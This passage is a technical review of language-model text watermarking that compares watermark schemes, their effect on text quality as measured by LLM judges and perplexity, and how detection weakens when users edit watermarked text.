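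The seed can still affect a single text even when the averages are stable. *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation by generating each chunk of text under several seeds and keeping the version with the best balance between green tokens and similarity to an unwatermarked version. With the soft watermark on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score over ten tasks from 17.6 to 21.5 at about the same detection rate.

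### Numbers that don't fit together

BART's quality scores in the seed table don't match those in the snooker examples. At g = 0.7 and δ = 6, the seed table gives 0.39 to 0.40, while the examples give 0.434. A stronger bias should also lower quality, but the seed table has lower scores at a weaker bias than the examples have at a stronger one. At g = 0.1, it gives 0.28 to 0.29 for δ = 6, while the examples give 0.336 for δ = 8. At g = 0.5, it gives 0.43 to 0.44 for δ = 3, while the examples give 0.450 for δ = 4.

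In all three cases, the score is lower in the seed table. The end marker doesn't explain the gaps. At g = 0.7 it is green after a full stop both in the main experiments and with seed 2, yet the score is 0.434 in the main experiments and 0.40 with seed 2. A different sample of articles or a change in the judging could be the cause, but Molenda and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

Both sets of numbers show quality falling as the watermark gets stronger, so the general shape of the trade-off holds despite the unexplained gap between them. The exact scores are less trustworthy. The gap is about 0.03 to 0.05, two or three times the difference between the two BART settings a provider might be choosing between, so scores are comparable only within the same table. The seed table also shows that the judge can give scores much lower than 0.336, so the compression of the scale isn't a fixed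 property of the judge.

### Small or large green lists?

The advice on green list size also seems contradictory. For mBART, Molenda and colleagues find that small green lists give better quality than large ones at the same detectability. But in an appendix comparing BART with Zephyr, they recommend large lists and warn that small ones behave unpredictably and "should be avoided".

Both can be right, because the best list size depends on how strong the bias is. The table assumes a 70-token text that must reach a z-score of 4, with green tokens having a total probability of exactly g at every step before the bias. It shows the green share and bias this requires, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which measures how far the watermark moves the model's probabilities. The last column gives the divergence when the bias is so strong that almost every token is green.

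| g | Green share needed | Bias needed | Divergence at that bias | Divergence at a very strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

With a small green list, green tokens are rare in ordinary text, so a modest increase is enough to stand out. But a very strong bias with the same list severely harms quality, because the model has to write almost everything with a tenth of its vocabulary. BART's results at δ = 6 fit this pattern. Its quality score is 0.28 to 0.29 at g = 0.1 and 0.39 to 0.40 at g = 0.7, while F0.5 is almost the same at both settings.

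Ajith and colleagues also found that small lists work well with a moderate bias. They tried list sizes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to find the setting that reached a fixed detection rate with the least effect on perplexity. For the soft watermark, the best size was 0.1 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B and 0.25 for OPT 6.8B, with biases between about 1.2 and 2.1. Perplexity is a weak guide to quality, but the task scores showed the same pattern. When they fixed g at 0.5 for LLaMA 7B, the share of performance it kept fell from 92% to 90%. The appendix's warning therefore seems too broad and should apply only to small lists with a strong bias.

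### Predicting the curve of a new model

Testing dozens of settings on every new model is slow, so Molenda and colleagues tried to predict a model's curve from BART's. This can work only if settings that are good or bad for BART are similarly good or bad for other models. They checked this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Compared with BART | Quality score | F0.5 |
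|---|---|---|
| mBART | 0.927 | 0.990 |
| Zephyr | 0.826 | 0.986 |

Detectability transfers very well between models. BART and mBART have almost identical F0.5 scores at the same watermark setting, even though one summarises and the other translates. Zephyr's scores tend to be slightly higher, mostly because its summaries are longer. Quality transfers less well, especially to Zephyr, where a linear fit from BART's scores explains only about 68% of the variance (a correlation of 0.826, squared). Perplexity transfers worst, with no clear linear relationship between models.

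The correlation with Zephyr is weaker because the relationship bends, and Molenda and colleagues divide it into three regions. Under weak watermarks, a large model keeps its quality while BART already loses some. Under medium watermarks, such as those with g = 0.5, quality falls in both models along a roughly straight line. Strong watermarks can produce meaningless text, and a setting's score on one model is then a poor predictor of its score on another.

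The prediction starts with a smooth curve through BART's points. For this they use a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, and fit it by minimising the points' average distance from the curve, after adjusting for how widely the two scores vary and how they vary together. They then test a few settings on the new model and fit one function that converts BART's F0.5 into the new model's and another that converts its quality score. Each is a straight line with a cap at the top. For quality, such a function could be

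predicted quality = min(0.5, a · BART quality + b).

Applying both functions to every point on BART's curve gives the predicted curve.

The two settings reported for both BART and Zephyr can illustrate the quality step. BART scores of 0.450 and 0.336 correspond to Zephyr scores of 0.491 and 0.438, which gives a slope of a = 0.465 and an intercept of b = 0.282. At g = 0.7 and δ = 6, where BART scores 0.434, the predicted score for Zephyr is 0.484. Any setting with a BART score above about 0.47 should not reduce Zephyr's quality. A real fit would need more points, preferably none from near-gibberish text, where the relationship no longer holds.

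Molenda and colleagues show predicted curves for Zephyr, mBART and a third system, labelled "Falcons.ai", which they don't describe. They report no prediction error and don't specify how many settings they tested to make each prediction. The correlations can't substitute for a prediction error, because they cover the whole range of settings and not just the mild ones. An error of 0.02 in quality would be enough to reverse the order of the two BART settings discussed above. They could have measured the error with data they already had, by fitting the functions on five settings and testing them on all the others.

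If the method is accurate enough, testing five settings on Zephyr, which takes under four hours, can replace testing fifty, which takes 38. Some later evidence suggests that curves carry over between models of similar size. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated their comparison of watermarks on Ministral-3-14B and got curves very similar to those for Llama-3.1-8B, except for Google's SynthID, which damaged the Ministral model's text badly at high strengths. Those two models are much closer in size than BART and Zephyr, though, and the prediction is most useful when a small model can stand in for a large one that takes longer to run.

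## Whether the trade-off holds for other watermarks and other measures

WaterJudge's curves come from one family of watermarks and one small judge. The trade-off might not hold for other watermarks, and it might look different under another measure of quality. Gloaguen and colleagues address both possibilities by deriving the soft watermark and several competing watermarks from a single optimisation problem.

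### Deriving the soft watermark

At each step the model gives every token k a probability p(k), and a watermark replaces it with a new probability q(k). To help the detector, the next token should be green as often as possible. That means maximising Σ q(k)·green(k), where green(k) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. With no other condition, the best watermark would pick green tokens whatever the model thought of them, and the text would be nonsense. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore limit the distortion, which for the soft watermark they measure by KL divergence:

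KL(q‖p) = Σ q(k) · ln(q(k)/p(k)).

This is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q moves probability to tokens that the model considers unlikely. The limit can also take the form of a price, so that the watermark maximises

Σ q(k)·green(k) − (1/δ) · KL(q‖p).

To find the maximum, one differentiates with respect to each q(k). The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivative has to equal the same constant ν for every token:

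green(k) − (1/δ) · (ln(q(k)/p(k)) + 1) = ν.

Solving for q(k) gives

q(k) ∝ p(k) · exp(δ·green(k)).

Taking logarithms shows that this adds δ to the logit of every green token, which is the soft watermark. A large δ means a small penalty on divergence. Because δ sets the size of the penalty and doesn't limit the divergence itself, the divergence it causes differs from step to step. If there were a fixed limit instead, and it were high enough, it would be best to ban red tokens altogether, as the hard watermark does.

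Gloaguen and colleagues checked the result on 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, written by Llama-3.1-8B. The soft watermark was the easiest to detect for a given KL divergence. When they measured distortion by χ² distance instead, a watermark derived from that distance was the easiest to detect for a given amount of distortion.

### KL divergence and the judge

WaterJudge's own numbers allow a rough test of whether KL divergence follows a judge's opinion. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, give a formula for the divergence per token:

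KL = δg′ − ln(1 + g(e^δ − 1)),

where g′ is the green share after the bias. It assumes that green tokens have a total probability of g at every step before the bias. That is reasonable when many next tokens are possible, but not when one word is almost certain.

The table shows the formula's results for six BART settings from WaterJudge's test of random seeds. The last column shows the results under the opposite assumption, that one token always has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is on the other list.

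| g | δ | Quality score | KL, probability spread evenly | KL, next token nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.89 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.28–0.29 | 2.15 | 2.88 |

With evenly spread probabilities, the setting g = 0.7 and δ = 6 should do less damage than g = 0.5 and δ = 3, but the judge scores it clearly lower. The last column ranks the settings in the judge's order, except for two that the judge scores almost the same. This is likely because a bias of 6 can override a word the model is almost sure of, while a bias of 3 usually can't. Neither column is exact, since real summaries contain some steps where the probabilities are evenly spread and others where the model is almost sure of the next word. But anyone who tunes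 a summariser's watermark with the simple formula could pick the wrong setting.

KL divergence also does not reflect which green tokens gain probability. Suppose a watermark can favour either one green token with probability 0.10 or ten with probability 0.01 each. Both choices give the same green share and the same divergence, but the second leads the model to write less likely words. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues prove this in general in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026). They also tested it by training a watermark into a model's weights. Perplexity rose by 2% to 4% when the watermark favoured only green tokens close to the model's first choice, and by 11% to 25% when it favoured random green tokens with the same total probability.

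### Distortion-free watermarks

A distortion-free watermark limits the damage only on average over all possible keys. The best-known kind uses random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. In the snooker example, "final", "last", "next" and "quarter" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number for each candidate, and the generator picks the token for which that number plus ln p is largest. If the numbers are 0.1, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.8, the sums are −0.8, 0.3, −1.9 and −1.5, so the model writes "last". Over all keys, "last" is picked exactly 30% of the time, as it would be without a watermark. The detector uses the key to check whether a text's tokens have unusually high numbers.

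For any single key, though, the distortion is large. The watermark has raised the probability of "last" from 0.30 to 1, a KL divergence of 1.2. The soft watermark's divergence can't exceed 0.69 at a step where green tokens have half the probability.

With the same key and prompt, the Gumbel watermark always produces the same text, so someone who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the optimal watermark always behaves this way if the only limit is on the average and the scores are continuous. They also measured the effect by generating 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and counting how many phrases the answers shared. With each watermark set to catch 95% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, those with the best perplexity tended to produce the least varied answers.

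WaterJudge generates one watermarked text per article, so it would miss a loss of variety between responses to the same prompt. A watermark that made a model give every student in a class the same essay could still score 0.5.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, keeps some randomness. In its simplest form, the generator draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a score of 0 or 1 that depends on the key. It keeps the token with the higher score and breaks ties at random. Neither candidate has an advantage on average over keys, so the average probabilities stay the same. Further knockout rounds strengthen the watermark signal.

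Gloaguen and colleagues plotted detection at a 1% false-positive rate against perplexity for all these schemes. Without raising perplexity, the Gumbel watermark was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. A new scheme that limits the average change in perplexity did better than both. It also came first when they measured accuracy on programming and mathematics problems, so its lead was probably not just a result of being judged on perplexity. Every scheme still showed a trade-off, with perplexity rising once they pushed detection past what a distortion-free watermark allows.

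### Judges that disliked a distortion-free watermark

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the theory. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2023) had Llama-2-7B continue about a thousand openings of Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, with and without a watermark. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored both versions, shown in random order, on seven criteria and chose the better one. For the soft watermark at g = 0.25 and δ = 4, it preferred the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of cases and the watermarked text in 25.5%. For a distortion-free watermark, the figures were 67.5% and 25.3%.

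GPT-4 judged the soft watermark more harshly, preferring the unwatermarked text in 75% of 200 news samples. A Llama-2-7B judge also tended to prefer the unwatermarked text, but it agreed with the GPT judges on only about half the samples. At δ = 2, the watermark barely affected the judge's preferences, though the detector could still find it.

These percentages aren't on the same scale as WaterJudge's scores. If a judge gives every watermarked text a 0.45 probability of being the better one, the WaterJudge quality score is 0.45, but the watermarked text loses every comparison if only verdicts are counted.

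Bias in the judge can't explain the distortion-free result by itself, so the texts must have differed in some way. If both versions came from the same distribution, a judge that received them in random order would choose each equally often, whatever its biases. Singh and Zou also trained a small classifier to tell the versions apart without the key, and it was right more than 80% of the time for the distortion-free watermark and 71% for the soft one.

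One possible cause is that Singh and Zou used the same key, 42, for every text, with a sequence of random numbers 256 steps long. The guarantee holds on average over keys and doesn't cover a single key used a thousand times. A classifier could learn the words this key makes more likely, and an unlucky key could lower quality overall.

Another possible explanation is that the watermarked and unwatermarked text were sampled at different temperatures. The temperature is a number that generators usually divide the logits by before applying softmax, and a low temperature makes the model choose its most likely words more often. A distortion-free watermark preserves the probabilities it is given. If those came from a higher temperature than the one used for the unwatermarked text, the watermarked text would look less coherent, which was one of the main faults the judge identified.

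Repeating the experiment with many keys and identical sampling settings would distinguish between these explanations. The result shows that one implementation of a distortion-free watermark produced text that a judge rated lower, but not that the method itself lowers quality.

Ratings from real users suggest that a watermark need not reduce quality. Dathathri, See and colleagues introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) and tested it on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), they compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for watermarked and unwatermarked responses and found no noticeable difference. Nature Asia adds that this result applies to SynthID-Text's non-distortionary mode. A second mode gives up a little quality for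 a stronger signal.

The test's size and setting make it strong evidence that the watermark didn't annoy users. It is weaker evidence about small errors, because each user saw one response and had no unwatermarked version to compare it with.

Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reported that Anthropic has since based Claude's text watermark on SynthID-Text and says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. The Gemini test supports that claim only indirectly, because it used a different model.

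### Comparing watermarks at equal strength

A watermark can seem to preserve text quality only because it is set too weak to detect. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adjusting each watermark until the detector catches the same share of watermarked texts, either 70% or 95% averaged over nine tasks, and then comparing quality. Lin and colleagues used the same benchmark and the 95% target two years later.

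On Llama2-7B-chat, the worst of four watermarks at 70% strength scored 14.5 on average, while the best at 95% strength scored 11.2. Comparing watermarks at different strengths could therefore reverse any ranking. The table shows the soft watermark's results by type of task. Each task has its own scoring scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Score without watermark | Detected, 70% target | Score, 70% target | Detected, 95% target | Score, 95% target |
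|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 17.8 | 0% | 13.8 | 90% | 7.7 |
| Reasoning and code | 37.5 | 41% | 20.6 | 80% | 19.8 |
| Long answers | 21.3 | 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 9.9 |
| Summaries | 23.3 | 92% | 20.2 | 100% | 10.2 |
| Open-ended instructions | 54.7 | 95% | 19.0 | 99% | 0.6 |
| All nine tasks | 28.3 | 71% | 18.6 | 95% | 10.7 |

The averaging overstates the damage a watermark has to do. The detector already caught every long answer at the weaker setting, so the stronger one halved the score without improving detection of those answers. Only short answers needed the stronger setting, because a few words can't hold enough green tokens. A provider that watermarked only longer texts could use a much weaker bias. WaterJudge avoids this problem by drawing a separate curve for each model and task, and a reader can compare settings at any level of detection.

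WaterBench also includes a human check that WaterJudge lacks. For open-ended instructions, GPT-4 chose between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. Tu and colleagues then asked three people to do the same for 100 answers from each of five models, with and without watermarks, collecting 1,500 votes. People preferred the unwatermarked Llama model's answer 50.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for GPT-4. Agreement between GPT-4 and each person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was above 0.6 and reached 0.83 for one person. Between the people, it was about 0.6.

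A strong judge can replace human raters for watermarked text, at least at the 70% strength that Tu and colleagues checked. This may not be true of FLAN-T5 3B, a much smaller judge.

### Measurements in 2026

Recent studies usually report detection either at a fixed false-positive rate or as AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. Their measures of quality vary more.

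*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared nine watermarking methods on encyclopedia and news text in six languages. It measured how far each watermark shifted the text's median perplexity and share of distinct words, up or down.

| Method | AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives | Perplexity shift | Shift in distinct-word share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
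| Soft watermark | 0.998 | 99.5% | 1.29 | 0.011 |
| EWD | 0.999 | 99.7% | 1.12 | 0.010 |
| SWEET | 0.999 | 99.5% | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| MorphMark | 0.990 | 96.4% | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| STELA | 0.998 | 99.5% | 1.18 | 0.011 |
| GumbelSoft | 0.990 | 97.8% | 1.20 | 0.065 |
| EXP (distortion-free) | 0.988 | 97.8% | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| SynthID-Text (distortion-free) | 0.997 | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0.006 |
| LUNA (distortion-free) | 0.996 | 98.7% | 0.05 | 0.003 |

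EXP, a Gumbel watermark, changed the text more than any other method despite its guarantee. Park and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers single tokens, not whole texts. Repetition is a plausible cause of the change. When a phrase recurs, the same context produces the same random numbers, which push the model towards the same continuation. LUNA switches the watermark off when a context repeats.

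Park and colleagues designed LUNA, a version of SynthID-Text that runs more knockout rounds where grammar leaves more choice. Its perplexity shift is 0.05 with the best variant for each language and type of text. With one variant throughout, the shift is 0.10 to 0.14, still the lowest in the table.

Smaller gaps in the table may not reflect real differences between watermarks. EWD changes only the detector and generates text in the same way as the soft watermark, so the 0.17 difference between their perplexity shifts must come from chance or small differences in setup. The table also reports only one strength per method. MorphMark disturbs the text less than the soft watermark but is harder to detect, so a weaker soft watermark might do just as well. Testing this would require a curve of results across strengths, or WaterBench's matching procedure.

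Hwang and colleagues do draw curves, using two measures of quality. They want to identify a stolen model, so they train the watermark into its weights and make it appear only in French. Severe damage to free writing can fail to show up on benchmarks with fixed answers. An earlier version of this method had looked almost harmless because accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. But when they had the same model write stories, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and GPT-5's average mark fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

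The same methods also had the better trade-off whether quality was measured by perplexity or by GPT-5. This partly restores confidence in perplexity, at least for comparing similar watermarks on the same task. It is still risky as the only target, because some of Hwang's watermarked models had lower perplexity than the original without clearly writing better.

### Predictable and edited text

The trade-off varies with what the model is writing. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. None performed consistently across the levels. Gu, Wang and colleagues note in *Invisible Entropy* that predictable text is still difficult for watermarks that change the logits. Axios reports the same limitation for SynthID-Text, which works better on stories than on factual answers.

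Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests models that fill in tokens out of order, using a temperature of 0.1. It notes that a watermark must distort the probabilities heavily at that setting to leave any signal. One remedy, which SWEET uses, is to apply the bias only where the model is uncertain. Its detector must run the model to find those places, so detection is slower and requires access to the model.

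Editing text after generation weakens the watermark signal. Qin and colleagues found that users' ordinary edits can substantially reduce detection, even when users don't intend to remove the watermark. In the soft watermark, the previous token determines the green list, so a token carries the signal only if it and its predecessor both survive. If a user replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, this holds for 0.75², or about 56%, of positions.

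Suppose 80% of the tokens were green before editing, with g = 0.5. The z-score of a 200-token text drops from 8.5 to 4.8, still above the usual threshold of 4. A 70-token summary, the typical length in WaterJudge, drops from 5.0 to 2.8 and is no longer detected. If the green list depends on the previous four tokens, as in the experiments of Gloaguen and colleagues, five tokens in a row must survive, and the 200-token text's score falls to 2.0.

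Editing can weaken other watermarks too. Axios reported that SynthID-Text held up under slight changes and paraphrasing, but Rijo reported that the detection rate for OpenAI's watermark was 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

WaterJudge scores only unedited text, and for short texts the settings that look best on its curves leave little margin for editing. A provider that expects users to revise what they copy would have to choose a stronger watermark bias and accept a lower quality score than the curve suggests.
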